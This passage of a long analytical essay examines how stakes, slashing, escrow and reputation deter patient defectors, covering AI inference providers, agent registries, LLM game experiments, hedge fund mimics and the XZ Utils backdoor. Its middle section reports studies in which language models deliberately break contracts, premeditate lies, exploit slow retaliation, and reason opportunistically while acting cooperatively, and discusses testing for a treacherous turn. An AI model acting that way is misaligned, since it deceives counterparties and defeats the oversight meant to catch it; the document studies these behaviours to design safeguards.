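Shang and colleagues assumed a different response curve for their simulations, which they call conservative. It is conservative for a provider that cheats all the time. But for that compressed model, the assumed signal is stronger than the measured one when the provider cheats on less than about half of its answers. At a tenth of the answers, the assumed signal is 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the measured one is 0.08. The experiment also used template prompts and substitutes that nobody had tuned to escape detection, which Shang and colleagues acknowledge as limits.

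Reputation-weighted slashing addresses the shrinking stake. The service estimates the probability that a provider is a cheat and takes a larger share of the stake as that probability rises. With the suggested settings, the share is about 21 percent for a newcomer and 50 percent for a known cheat. Clean audits gradually lower the estimate, but a single detection raises it to certainty, and under the updating rule no number of clean audits can then lower it. An honest provider that suffered one false alarm would therefore lose half its remaining stake at every later one. A real service would need some way to restore such a provider's reputation.

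Releasing the stake slowly, or vesting, deals with providers that cheat heavily and then leave. A departing provider gets its stake back gradually over 200 rounds, and the service can slash whatever it still holds. If a round is a day, the average dollar stays locked for 100 days, which costs an honest provider about 1.4 percent of its stake at an interest rate of 5 percent a year. A false alarm during those 200 days can also cost the provider part of the remaining balance. EigenLayer already has a shorter version of this rule. According to EigenCloud's *Slashing on Mainnet is Coming Soon*, withdrawals take 14 days so that services can still slash the money during that time.

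The simulations compare this combined design with two ordinary systems that take 40 or 50 percent of the stake each time they detect cheating. The percentages below show how much more a cheating provider earned than an honest one.

| Cheating strategy | 40% slash | 50% slash | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at the most profitable steady rate | 13.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| Cheating and then leaving | 13.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% |
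| Cheating on half of all queries | 5.2% | 4.2% | 5.1% |

In the first two rows, the combined design cuts the profit from cheating by 54 and 31 percent compared with the 40 percent slash. Shang and colleagues emphasize these figures. Compared with the 50 percent slash, the reductions are 34 and 21 percent. The combined design barely changes the profit of a provider that cheats on half of its queries, and all three strategies remain profitable.

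This is partly because Shang and colleagues deliberately gave the combined design a weak starting penalty of 10 percent of the stake. With a starting penalty of 20 percent, steady cheating earned an extra 2.9 percent, and cheating and then leaving roughly broke even. At 30 percent, neither strategy was profitable. But these runs audited at least 20 percent of rounds, while the calibration to real services assumes 0.5 to 1 percent.

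### When one answer is worth far more than the rest

In this model, every cheat saves the same known amount, which a service can estimate by comparing the prices of the two AI models. The model covers a provider that patiently collects small gains, but it leaves out a large final payoff. EigenAI's intended uses include judging prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A provider could answer honestly for a year, keep its stake intact and then falsify the one answer that settles a large bet.

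If the false answer is worth V, the one-round condition applies with V in place of Δ:

S ≥ V/(c·α), which is 500V when c = 0.01 and α = 0.2.

The discount factor doesn't matter here. The 130-fee stake deters an endless stream of small cheats at δ = 0.95, but it deters a single payoff only up to about a quarter of a fee.

In practice, such an answer would have far more than a 1 percent chance of being checked, because whoever lost the bet would probably challenge it. The answer also stays provisional until the challenge period ends, so a successful challenge can stop the payoff. Alves and colleagues account for this in their incentive test, under which cheating is unprofitable if (1 − π)·G is less than π times the amount slashed, where π is the chance of a successful challenge and G is the largest possible gain. If a successful challenge is 90 percent likely, protecting a $1 million bet takes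 a slash of about $111,000.

The service would still have to know what the answer is worth, and EigenAI encrypts its records of queries. Customers are better placed to know, and Alves and colleagues suggest that customers might eventually be able to buy extra audits on demand. But even an audit of every query checks only that the contracted model produced the answer. If someone plants false evidence in the documents the model reads, every re-run will reproduce the same wrong answer.

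## AI agents that earn a reputation and can abandon it

An inference provider that answers honestly for a year and then falsifies one valuable answer exploits the reputation it has built. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes when this is worthwhile. In the model, a client repeatedly decides whether to trust an adviser without knowing whether it is a friend, who wants her to do well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She can judge the adviser only by its conduct, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while.

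### Why an enemy waits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the client asks for advice three times, with $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 at stake. She gains the stake if she follows true advice and loses it if she follows false advice. An enemy gains whatever she loses and loses whatever she gains. She can also ignore the advice and get nothing, and once she catches a lie, she ignores all later advice.

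An enemy who lies at the first opportunity gains $1,000. One who waits for the second gives up $1,000 and then gains $3,000, for a net gain of $2,000. One who waits for the third gives up $4,000 and then gains $10,000, for a net gain of $6,000. So the enemy tells the truth twice and lies when $10,000 is at stake. If all three stakes were $1,000, waiting would gain nothing and the enemy would lie at once.

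If the client is 60 percent sure that the adviser is a friend, she should follow the last piece of advice anyway, because she gains $2,000 on average. But she is still only 60 percent sure after two truthful answers, because both kinds of adviser would have given them.

A more suspicious client is harder to fool. If she starts out only 40 percent sure that the adviser is honest, she will ignore the last piece of advice unless she becomes more confident. In equilibrium, an enemy now lies a third of the time in the second round, when $3,000 is at stake. A truthful answer in that round therefore raises her confidence to 50 percent, and she follows the last advice 60 percent of the time. The enemy then expects $3,000 whether it lies in the second round or waits until the last. An honest record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest adviser would already have lied.

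*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a longer example, in which a board fills the same post five times. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more capable one is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own, and the board thinks there is only a one in three chance that he shares its aims. The board would pick the dull candidate for a single term, but over five terms it hires the capable one, who follows the board's policy for the first three terms whatever his aims. If his aims differ from the board's, he defects half the time in the fourth term and always in the fifth. The board's expected total is still about 4.2, against 2.5 from the dull candidate, because a betrayal in the last term does no more harm than one in any other term.

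The client and the board also know how much is at stake each time, whereas Drift's contributors did not know that opening a file put $285 million at risk.

A careful partner may choose to raise the stakes over time, even though rising stakes also suit a patient defector. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related game in which the adviser's motives are known and the person acting on the advice may be biased. When the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best by starting with small decisions and moving on to larger ones. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first decisions and the faster the stakes grow. This schedule gives a biased player just enough reason to keep cooperating in each period, but the largest temptation still comes at the end.

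### Markets where a new identity is cheap

Gatta and colleagues apply their model mainly to three recent technical standards that let AI agents build reputations among strangers. The oldest, x402, dates from May 2025 and lets software pay for data, computing power and other services through ordinary web requests, using dollar-pegged tokens. ERC-8004, proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, gives each agent an entry in a public registry, where clients can attach ratings and others can attach proofs about how the agent works. ERC-8183 followed in February 2026 and handles payment for jobs. A client puts the money in escrow, an agent submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets paid or the client gets a refund.

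An ERC-8004 entry shows which blockchain address controls an agent, but it may not show which person or company does. The controller can abandon an agent with a bad record and register another. In AgentCity, by contrast, every agent can be traced to a responsible human.

According to Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), both ERC standards are still drafts but already run on several blockchains. Moonbeam is developing a guarantee service for agents' jobs, so it has an interest in the debate it describes. Participants in the ERC-8183 discussion broadly agree that agents should post a bond, but disagree about what should happen to a slashed bond. The proposals so far would destroy it, while Moonbeam wants it to go to the client, up to the amount of the damage.

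A dishonest agent loses the same amount whether or not the client receives the forfeited bond. But a client who can recover money has more reason to report a theft, which raises the chance of detection. The client also has more reason to make a false accusation, as employers do when they can keep a forfeited bond. Clients seem to need encouragement to report. Moonbeam cites a participant who counted twelve requests to resolve a dispute across 96,475 registered agents. Many of those agents may do little business, but a penalty that depends on such requests will miss a lot of misconduct if hardly anyone files them.

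### When a good reputation tempts

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the level of an agent's ratings, F, and the maturity of its track record, M, both run from 0 to 1. If the agent works honestly at quality q, they change as follows:

F_next = (1 − λ)·F + λ·s(q)

M_next = (1 − ρ)·M + ρ·σ(F, M)

Here s(q) is the rating that work of quality q earns, and σ is the amount of new evidence the agent's activity generates. The numbers λ and ρ set how quickly new ratings and evidence replace old ones.

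Reputation brings in business worth v(F, M) per period. In the numerical work, v is the square root of F·M, so an agent with perfect ratings but almost no track record gets very little business. An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of business and pays for the quality of its work. It must also lock up a stake of k dollars per dollar of business, which costs it i per staked dollar each period because it could have used the money elsewhere.

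The agent can instead steal a share θ of the business in its care. It then loses its stake, pays R to re-establish itself, and starts again with a low F and M. Its immediate gain is (θ − k)·v − R.

To compare the two choices, Gatta and colleagues look at the limiting case in which reputation hardly moves from one period to the next. Ratings then barely respond to the agent's work, so the cost of quality drops out. If δ is the discount factor and V₀ is the value of starting again, stealing pays when

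(θ − k)·v − R + δ·V₀ > (f − i·k)·v / (1 − δ).

The left side is what the agent gets by stealing now and starting over, and the right side is the present value of staying honest. Both grow with v. With no stake, each extra dollar of business adds θ to what the agent can steal and f/(1 − δ) to the value of its present and future fees. A better reputation therefore strengthens the incentive to stay honest if f/(1 − δ) is larger than θ, and the temptation to steal if θ is larger.

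In the paper's baseline, an agent can steal 70 percent of its business and earns a 6 percent fee. With δ = 0.95, the fees on a dollar of business are worth $1.20, so a better reputation strengthens discipline. With δ = 0.9, they are worth only 60 cents, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive. The effect reverses at a δ of about 0.914.

Theft is not immediately profitable even at δ = 0.9, because the agent has to cover the cost of starting again. The baseline sets R at 5 percent of the largest possible volume of business, and a restarted agent gets 1 percent of that volume. With these numbers, the formula implies that theft becomes profitable when the agent's business reaches about 45 percent of the maximum. An agent that joined with no plan to steal could therefore start stealing once its business grows large enough.

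Patient agents are easier to deter here because they put more weight on the fees they would lose. For the inference providers in the previous section, patience made partial slashing less effective because cheating didn't end the stream of savings. But the threat of losing fees only deters an agent that wants them, and the group that robbed Drift was never interested in an honest trading firm's income.

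### What an agent loses by starting again

An agent can keep its identity after a theft. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that must start from scratch with one that keeps its name and receives a terrible rating. If λ is 0.1, that rating lowers the second agent's score by only a tenth, and the record behind the score keeps growing. They prove that, if the value of future business is held fixed, theft is at least as attractive when more of the reputation survives it. In their numerical solutions, forcing the agent to restart generally makes theft profitable in fewer situations.

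ERC-8004 does not specify how to combine ratings, so each marketplace must decide whether a proven theft counts as one bad review or wipes out the whole record. But losing an agent's reputation can't hurt its controller more than starting again would, because the controller can always register a new agent. The marketplace could make starting again less profitable by giving newcomers less business, but this would also hurt honest newcomers.

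The formula also overstates how long an agent takes to rebuild its reputation after a restart. When reputation changes very slowly, an agent that loses its record effectively never regains it, so the formula is most accurate where a new identity is least useful. Gatta and colleagues compared the formula with full numerical solutions and found that its boundary between honesty and theft almost coincides with the numerical one when the update rates λ and ρ are 0.001. As the rates rise towards 0.2, the two boundaries diverge, and temptation no longer moves consistently in one direction as reputation improves.

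The model leaves out another way to make restarting easier, which is to run several agents at once. While a controller uses one agent to rob clients, its spare agents can build up honest records, and it can then switch to one that already has a good reputation. A marketplace with only separate registry entries would not know that the same controller runs both agents and that it should slash both stakes.

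### What a stake adds, and what it costs

A small stake can be enough when future fees already provide most of the deterrence. In the example with δ = 0.9, suppose locked capital costs 3 percent per period. By the formula, a stake of about 8 percent of an agent's business then deters even the largest agent from stealing 70 percent of that business.

An agent that intends to leave for good is not deterred by the loss of future fees or the cost of starting again, so deterring it takes a stake of about 66 percent of the business in its care. This figure relies on the model's assumption that the market detects every theft and takes the whole stake. If the market catches only half of the thieves, the required stake rises to about 136 percent.

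Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger stake can make theft more tempting. A thief loses the stake once, while an honest agent pays i per staked dollar in every period to keep it locked up. Those payments have a present value of i/(1 − δ) per staked dollar. If i is greater than 1 − δ, they come to more than the dollar a thief loses.

For example, one of their numerical experiments uses a 10 percent fee, a 7.5 percent cost of locked capital, δ = 0.95 and a stealable share of 99 percent. With no stake, honest work is worth $2.00 per dollar of business and theft is worth 99 cents, not counting the restart. A 50 percent stake cuts the value of theft to 49 cents and the value of honest work to $1.25, so the advantage of honesty falls from $1.01 to 76 cents.

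The agent still prefers to be honest. Gatta and colleagues prove more generally that, in the limiting case, raising the stake never makes an honest agent switch to theft, provided that locked capital costs less per dollar than the fee. A larger stake can therefore increase the temptation to steal only when future fees are worth more than everything the agent could steal, and in that case agents with a good reputation are far from stealing.

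The result could fail if locking up the stake cost so much that honest work made a loss. With a 6 percent fee and a 50 percent stake, capital would have to cost more than 12 percent per period. That is very unlikely if a period is a day, but it could happen with jobs that tie up a stake for a year or more. Gatta and colleagues call this case over-staking, exclude it, and leave it to future work.

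Their numerical solutions of the full model support the general picture. They measure the share of all combinations of F and M in which theft is the best choice, for discount factors from 0.925 to 0.975 and capital costs from 1 to 7.5 percent. The share generally falls as the stake rises, and it is smaller for more patient agents. The highest capital cost, 7.5 percent, appears to break their assumption because it exceeds the baseline fee of 6 percent, but even there the stake is too small to make honest work unprofitable. In a separate test with δ = 0.9 and very slow updates, raising the stake in steps from 0 to 30 percent eventually left no combination in which theft was the best choice.

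Among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake also never improves their work and can make it worse, because extra business becomes less profitable and so a good rating is worth less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. To find it, a marketplace must know the agent's discount factor and how much the agent could steal, and neither appears in a registry.

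### How language models behave

AI agents do break agreements when the other side can no longer respond. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), three language models carried out simulated catering contracts as either customer or supplier. Each contract ran for eleven weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries, and the models were instructed to maximize their own payoff. In the main comparison, the other party was a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it first.

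As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract in 90 percent of 180 games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. In turns before any breach by the supplier, it complied 83 percent of the time. Its payoff was about 6.5 percent higher than that of a customer programmed to comply. Refusing an earlier payment would have stopped the deliveries, but after the last delivery the supplier had nothing left to withhold. Game theory predicts this defection when both sides know which round is the last.

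Suppliers broke between 16 and 42 percent of contracts, depending on the model. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then stopped. Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help classify the reasoning behind the breaches. They judged 93.6 percent of customer breaches and 55.6 percent of supplier breaches deliberate, though they call this analysis preliminary. Breaches stayed about as common when the terms were easier to meet, so difficult contracts do not explain the pattern.

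Breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent when the prompt forbade unprovoked breaches or told the models to expect repeated dealings. An owner can therefore do a lot to make an agent keep its promises by instructing it to, but a client can't know whether the owner did. Escrow is a more dependable protection against the customers' most common breach, withholding the last payment. Under ERC-8183, the client's money is already in escrow when the agent submits its work, so the client can't simply keep it.

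Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied whether models plan to break their word. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. A broken announcement counted as premeditated if the private plan already described the action the agent took.

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent were premeditated. How often models broke their announcements varied widely between games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent in a game about splitting a restaurant bill and 15.3 percent in one that rewards a group according to its least hardworking member. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent. Some of the lies hurt nobody. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one,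 which left the whole group better off.

A patient defector would start out honest and begin to lie later. Shi and colleagues found rising deception in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game in which all five agents used the same model. In that combination, a game where one player has to volunteer for a costly task, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 10 percent of its announcements to breaking between 33 and 38 percent. Yet only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements in that game were premeditated. In most other combinations, the agents either lied from the start or became more honest. The agents therefore did plenty of planning within a round, but showed little sign of building trust in order to betray it later.

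Agents can also take advantage of slow punishment. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 simulated seconds. An agent earned 3 points a second when both cooperated and 5 when it alone defected. With a five-second delay, a defector could gain about 10 extra points before the other agent's retaliation took effect. The prompt mentioned the delay but did not suggest exploiting it.

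Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues think that long delays increase the incentive to defect but slow the cycle of retaliation. One agent took the lack of a response to its first defection as a sign of patience and defected again. The experiment used only ten trials per setting and gave the agents unusual personalities, highly agreeable but not very conscientious, so the exact shape of the curve may not hold for other agents.

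*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das, Dube and colleagues, 2026) reports a game that looks more like a betrayal. A 14-billion-parameter model played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing when the game would end. Against an opponent that always cooperated, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. But the model gained nothing by waiting, because this opponent would have tolerated defection from the first round. Sentence-by-sentence measurements of the model's beliefs in a later round showed it moving towards defection soon after concluding that the opponent always cooperates. Its early cooperation therefore looks more like the result of uncertainty about the opponent than of patiently waiting to defect.

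### What short games can show about long campaigns

These experiments show that language models will break a promise for a small gain, often deliberately, when their instructions reward it and nobody can retaliate, so a bond or escrow is sensible for ordinary jobs. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent would do over hundreds of jobs, because none of the games lets it carry a reputation to new clients, take on more valuable work as that reputation grows, or steal and start again under a new name.

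Good behaviour in such games is especially weak evidence. In the three-round example, an enemy gives true advice while $1,000 and $3,000 are at stake, so a test that stopped there could not distinguish the enemy from a friend. The same problem arises when people test an AI system for a treacherous turn.

Reading an agent's reasoning could help to distinguish them. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored the actions, reasoning and messages of 11 models in 24 games, and found cases where models behaved cooperatively but reasoned opportunistically, which a score based on outcomes would have missed. But an agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its choice. Shi and colleagues point out that the private plans in their study are only self-reports. Das and colleagues found traces of ideas such as fear of punishment in their model's internal activity even where its written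 reasoning did not mention them.

Each prompt in the games also gives the agent its goal and recent history. An agent running a campaign like the one against Drift would have to pursue one goal for six months, across many conversations and with different people. An agent that breaches a contract after being told to maximize its payoff is also doing roughly what its owner asked. The breach is a reason to worry about owners who use agents as tools, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent would pursue a final payoff of its own.

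A closer test would let agents build up a record over many jobs, give them more money to handle over time, and allow them to steal it and register again under a new identity. Researchers could vary the fee, the stake and the cost of a new identity, and check whether agents start stealing near the point that the model by Gatta and colleagues predicts. The test would still miss an agent that leaves the money alone because it expects a much larger prize outside the experiment.

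## Fund managers who hide losses until the end

The agents in the last section had to do honest work before they had a reputation worth abusing. But a fund manager can build a good record without investing skill, by selling bets that make a little money in most years and lose everything in a rare one. Investors see steady gains, pay the manager for them, and learn about the risk only when the loss occurs.

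Hedge funds are investment pools that face little regulation, and their usual fees reward managers for hiding losses until the end. A manager typically takes 1 to 2 percent of the fund each year, plus an incentive fee of 20 percent of the fund's returns above an agreed benchmark. The manager shares the gains but pays nothing back after a loss. Foster and Young (2008) point out in *The Hedge Fund Game* that many funds also report only their audited gains and losses, so investors don't know what the fund holds.

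### How to manufacture a good record

Suppose a manager has $100 million from investors and keeps it in cash, which earns nothing, and his benchmark is also zero. He sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10 percent chance, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens by the end of the year. At the fair price of $100,000 each, he can sell 111 contracts, because the fund then holds about $111 million, just enough to pay every buyer.

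In nine years out of ten, the event doesn't happen and the fund gains about 11 percent. In the other year, the buyers take everything. A 90 percent chance of $111 million is worth $100 million, so investors gain nothing on average even before fees. But 59 percent of the managers who do this get through five years without a loss (0.9 to the fifth power), and 35 percent get through ten.

In an earlier version of their paper, Foster and Young (2007) tell this story about a fictional manager named Oz, who also earns 4 percent interest and charges the usual 2 and 20 percent. Oz can expect to collect more than $19 million over five years. If the fund crashes, he can open another under a different name.

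Few real managers would do anything so transparent. Foster and Young borrow a more realistic example from the economist Andrew Lo, in which a manager sells insurance against a fall of more than about 7 percent in the S&P 500 over the next one to three months. The insurance usually expires unused, and the manager keeps the premiums. Many funds that invest in stocks have returns similar to those from this trade, although that doesn't prove their managers intend to deceive anyone.

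### Why a mimic can copy any record

*Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that no payment scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. The paper compares a skilled manager, who reliably beats the benchmark, with a mimic, who cannot beat it on average but can trade options at fair prices.

Let x_t be the factor by which the skilled manager beats the benchmark in year t. In the example above, every x_t is 1.11. At the start of year t, the mimic picks an event with probability 1 − 1/x_t, such as the stock index ending the year above a certain level. Since the index can end anywhere in a continuous range, some level has exactly the right probability. He sells as many contracts on that event as the fund can cover. With probability 1/x_t, the event doesn't happen and the fund beats the benchmark by a factor of exactly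 x_t. Otherwise the fund is empty.

He repeats this every year. Over T years, his chance of matching the skilled manager's whole record is 1/P, where

P = x₁·x₂·…·x_T.

Investors who see only returns can't tell the two records apart, so they must pay the same fees for both. If the skilled manager earns total fees of M, the mimic expects at least M/P, and more if he also collects something in the year of the crash. The mimic never owes anything, because the contract has no penalties.

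For a manager who beats the benchmark by 3 percent a year for ten years, P is 1.34, so a mimic has a 74 percent chance of matching her and can expect to earn at least 74 percent of her fees. On average, she leaves the fund 34 percent larger than he does. Investors therefore pay the mimic at least as much as they pay her per dollar of expected final value.

More frequent reports don't help. A mimic can match a skilled manager's daily results by taking a tiny risk of ruin each day, and his chance of lasting ten years is still 74 percent.

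A long record eventually shows whether a manager is skilled, but too slowly to help an investor. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, imagine an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or a mimic. If the manager beats the market by 8 percent every year, the investor needs about 38 years of returns to be 95 percent sure that the manager is skilled. At 11 percent a year, it takes 28 years. The same problem arises in Sobel's model, where an adviser's truthful answers reveal little while an enemy would also be telling the truth.

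### Paying the manager later

Investors can hold the manager's fees in escrow until an agreed date and cancel them if the fund collapses. Alternatively, the contract can include a clawback, which lets investors take back fees they have already paid after a loss.

To see how much this helps, suppose the $100 million fund charges 20 percent of each year's gain and no other fee. Investors neither add nor withdraw money, and the escrow account earns nothing. All the fees stay in escrow until the end of year five or year ten, and the manager loses them all if the fund crashes before then.

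| | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Mimic's chance of surviving | 59% | 35% |
| Mimic's expected fees, paid yearly | $9.6 million | $18.3 million |
| Mimic's expected fees, with escrow | $7.8 million | $11.7 million |
| Fees of a skilled manager with the same returns, with escrow | $13.3 million | $33.6 million |

Escrow reduces what the mimic expects to keep by 18 percent over five years and by 36 percent over ten. This saves investors money but gives him no reason to stay away, because everything in the account came from them and at worst he will have worked for nothing. Even if he discounts future income at 5 percent a year, the ten-year arrangement is worth $7.2 million to him at the start.

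The longer wait widens the gap between the mimic and the skilled manager, because the mimic expects 59 percent of her fees over five years and only 35 percent over ten. But he can choose a safer bet. If he aims to gain 3 percent a year instead of 11, he is again 74 percent likely to last ten years.

Noe and Young consider a similar case, in which a trader beats the market by 5 percent a year at a 5 percent annual risk of ruin. Five yearly bonuses total 5 percent of the fund, while a single bonus after five years is 5.6 percent because the gains compound. These figures assume that the trader survives. After accounting for the chance of losing the bonus, both arrangements are worth about 4.3 percent of the fund, which still supports their conclusion that the delay hardly changes the incentive to take risks.

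A clawback works no better than escrow, and it works worse if the manager has spent the money or put it out of reach.

### Deposits that drive away the wrong people

Delayed fees can't leave the mimic worse off than when he started, so investors might ask him to deposit his own money. In the one-year example, he has a 90 percent chance of earning $2.2 million in fees, so he expects about $2 million. He also has a 10 percent chance of a crash, which would cost him his deposit. A deposit of about $20 million therefore removes his expected profit. This is the one-round condition, adjusted because a crash also wipes out the fee.

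The quantities in this calculation are easy to estimate, because the contract fixes the fee and everyone notices the crash. But the deposit fails because it also drives away the skilled manager. While $20 million of her money is in escrow, she can't invest it at the 11 percent she knows how to earn. She loses $2.2 million a year, which is exactly the fee that investors offer her, so she would do just as well investing her own money without them.

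The two thresholds coincide in general. With a deposit D, fees M and the same P as before, the mimic stays away if

M/P ≤ D·(1 − 1/P),

and the skilled manager stays away if

M ≤ D·(P − 1).

Multiplying the mimic's condition by P gives the skilled manager's condition. So if both care only about their average earnings, any deposit large enough to deter the mimic also deters the skilled manager.

If managers can keep their deposits invested in the fund, the deposit no longer costs the honest manager anything. But the manager hiding losses also loses nothing on average, because his deposit is now part of a fair bet. Foster and Young add that he can cancel most of that risk by trading privately in the opposite direction.

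Deposits are an unusually bad way to screen fund managers. *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, by Gertler, Green and Wolfram, reports a randomized trial in which a digital lender offered some applicants a loan that required a temporary, fully refundable deposit. Fewer people took the loan, but those who took it repaid substantially more reliably, because the deposit mostly put off riskier borrowers. A deposit can sort people when tying up money is harder for the ones the lender wants to avoid. Among fund managers, tying up money is hardest for the most talented, who have the best alternative use for it.

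The thresholds coincide exactly only under some strong assumptions. A mimic who would be ruined by losing $20 million may refuse a much smaller deposit, unless he can hedge it. A skilled manager may need outside money to pay for data and staff. She then couldn't earn 11 percent on $20 million alone, so she gives up less by depositing it. In either case, some deposits would deter him but not her. But a $20 million deposit also excludes talented people who don't have that much.

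Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, find a way around the result without relaxing those assumptions. Their scheme pools the deposits of several managers and redistributes them according to performance, so that money from weak managers compensates strong ones for what they gave up. They prove that this can keep out everyone but the best if no manager can more than double a fund in one period. Investors can usually ensure this by choosing a short period. But the scheme still requires managers to put up large sums, and Lagziel and Lehrer present it as possible without recommending it.

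### What investors in real funds have paid

Investors often pay fees on gains that later disappear. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied nearly 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. The funds' contracts set an average incentive fee of 19 percent of profits, but over the whole period investors paid 49.6 percent, or $113.3 billion on total profits of $228.2 billion. After paying management fees too, investors kept about 36 cents of every dollar the funds earned above the risk-free interest rate. The amounts paid and kept are estimates, because Ben-David and colleagues inferred fees and profits before fees from the returns that funds reported after fees.

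About half of the gap between 19 and 49.6 percent exists because investors can't set one fund's losses against another fund's gains. In 2008, the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, and investors still paid $4.4 billion to the managers who had made money.

Most of the rest comes from investors withdrawing after a loss, which adds 8.4 percentage points to the effective fee rate, and managers closing their funds, which adds 5.4. Most funds have a high-water mark, a rule that the manager earns no further incentive fee until the fund has recovered its earlier losses, but this protects only investors who stay in a fund that survives.

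In a 2021 revision, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that later losses offset 60 percent of the gains on which managers had earned incentive fees. Funds that lost money over their lifetimes still collected incentive fees of about 0.8 percent of their assets per year. By contrast, private equity funds, which buy and sell whole companies, had an effective incentive fee rate of only about 22 percent under a similar 20 percent agreement, perhaps partly because their investors usually commit money for many years.

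These figures don't show how many managers are mimics. Honest managers with volatile returns would produce the same pattern, since some would do well, collect fees and then lose the gains. If every fund had been run by a mimic, investors would have earned no profit in total and the effective rate would have been infinite. The figures do show that the usual contract pays a great deal for temporary gains, whether or not the manager intended them to be temporary. They also suggest that escrow and clawbacks could save investors money, even though neither would keep mimics out.

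### Seeing the positions

Foster and Young conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks can't solve the problem unless investors also see managers' positions and strategies. Seeing them would expose Oz immediately, because anyone could tell that the fund had $111 million in total and would owe all of it if a single event happened.

Investors could then limit the possible loss instead of trying to infer skill from returns. If a fair bet loses an amount L with probability p, a manager who takes 20 percent of the gains expects a fee of 0.2·p·L. With all $100 million at risk and p at 10 percent, his expected fee is $2 million a year. If investors allow a loss of at most $20 million, the same 10 percent risk gives him an expected fee of $400,000. To get back to $2 million, he would have to take a bet that loses half the time, and his record would soon look mediocre. Lagziel and Lehrer describe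 related work by He and colleagues, which shows that an investor who can monitor managers and stop them before they lose everything can screen out the unskilled ones.

Such a limit also rules out some honest strategies, including selling disaster insurance at a good price. Disclosure has a drawback too, because a rival may be able to copy a skilled manager just by seeing her positions. Foster and Young compare the industry to a car market in which every engine is locked in a black box because patent law doesn't protect it. Showing the positions only to an independent risk auditor bound to secrecy would reduce this danger, but investors would then have to pay the auditor and trust the auditor's judgment.

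That judgment is difficult when a position is dangerous only if it is more likely to fail than the manager believes. Suppose the market prices an event at 10 percent and a manager sells insurance against it because she thinks the true figure is 2 percent. The fund gains nearly 9 percent a year on average if she is right and nothing if the market is right. In both cases, it holds the same position and returns 11 percent in every year without the event. An auditor who initially thought the two figures equally likely would need about 35 such years in a row to be 95 percent sure that she was right.

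Noe and Young emphasize that risky positions often look normal. A manager can create the same pattern of returns with borrowed money in currency markets, with government debt, or by selling insurance against companies' defaults, and he may sincerely believe that he has found a bargain. The trader in their example holds his dangerous options for only a month each year, so an auditor who looks at the books every December could miss them. Foster and Young warn in the 2007 version that managers can use derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on another asset) to get round measures of risk, and that it is extremely hard to design a measure that prevents this.

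### How far a mimic resembles a patient defector

Like the group that robbed Drift, a mimic has a record that looks honest until a large loss arrives. His good years also make that loss larger because they increase the money he manages. Oz's fund grows by about 11 percent a year after fees, and investors who admire his results may give him more. *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015) models star funds that abuse their reputation in this way, charging investors more and exposing them to rare, severe losses.

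But a mimic earns fees all along, so he need not be patient. He gains nothing from the disaster and would prefer that it never came. In the example, 59 percent of mimics could retire after five years without anyone discovering what they had done. A patient defector earns little or nothing until its last move, so delaying ordinary pay would barely affect its plans. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, find that managers are more likely to take hidden risks when they are impatient, and propose long-term contracts that adjust the payment date based on the manager's results so far. Those contracts are meant to stop skilled managers from gambling, which is easier than keeping out unskilled ones.

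The difference also affects how much inspection can achieve. A mimic's dangerous position is on the fund's books while the danger exists, though an auditor may misjudge it. But an auditor who examined the Drift group's vault in February 2026 would probably have found an ordinary trading account.

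## XZ Utils and Volt Typhoon: access gained years before use

Jia Tan was the name on an account that helped maintain XZ Utils, a free file-compression program found on nearly every Linux computer. The account did useful work for more than two years before adding a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever had built it, in February 2024. Anyone who had inspected the account's work before then would have found little wrong with it.

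Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, broke into American power, water and transport networks. In some cases it kept its access for at least five years, apparently to save it for a crisis. In both this case and XZ Utils, the intruder gained little or nothing from the access while holding it, so it is hard to say how large a bond would have been needed to deter the intrusion.

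### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin and others designed the XZ file format between 2005 and 2008, and Collin was still maintaining the software in his spare time in 2021. Cox (2024) reconstructed the attack that followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, mostly from public emails and code records.

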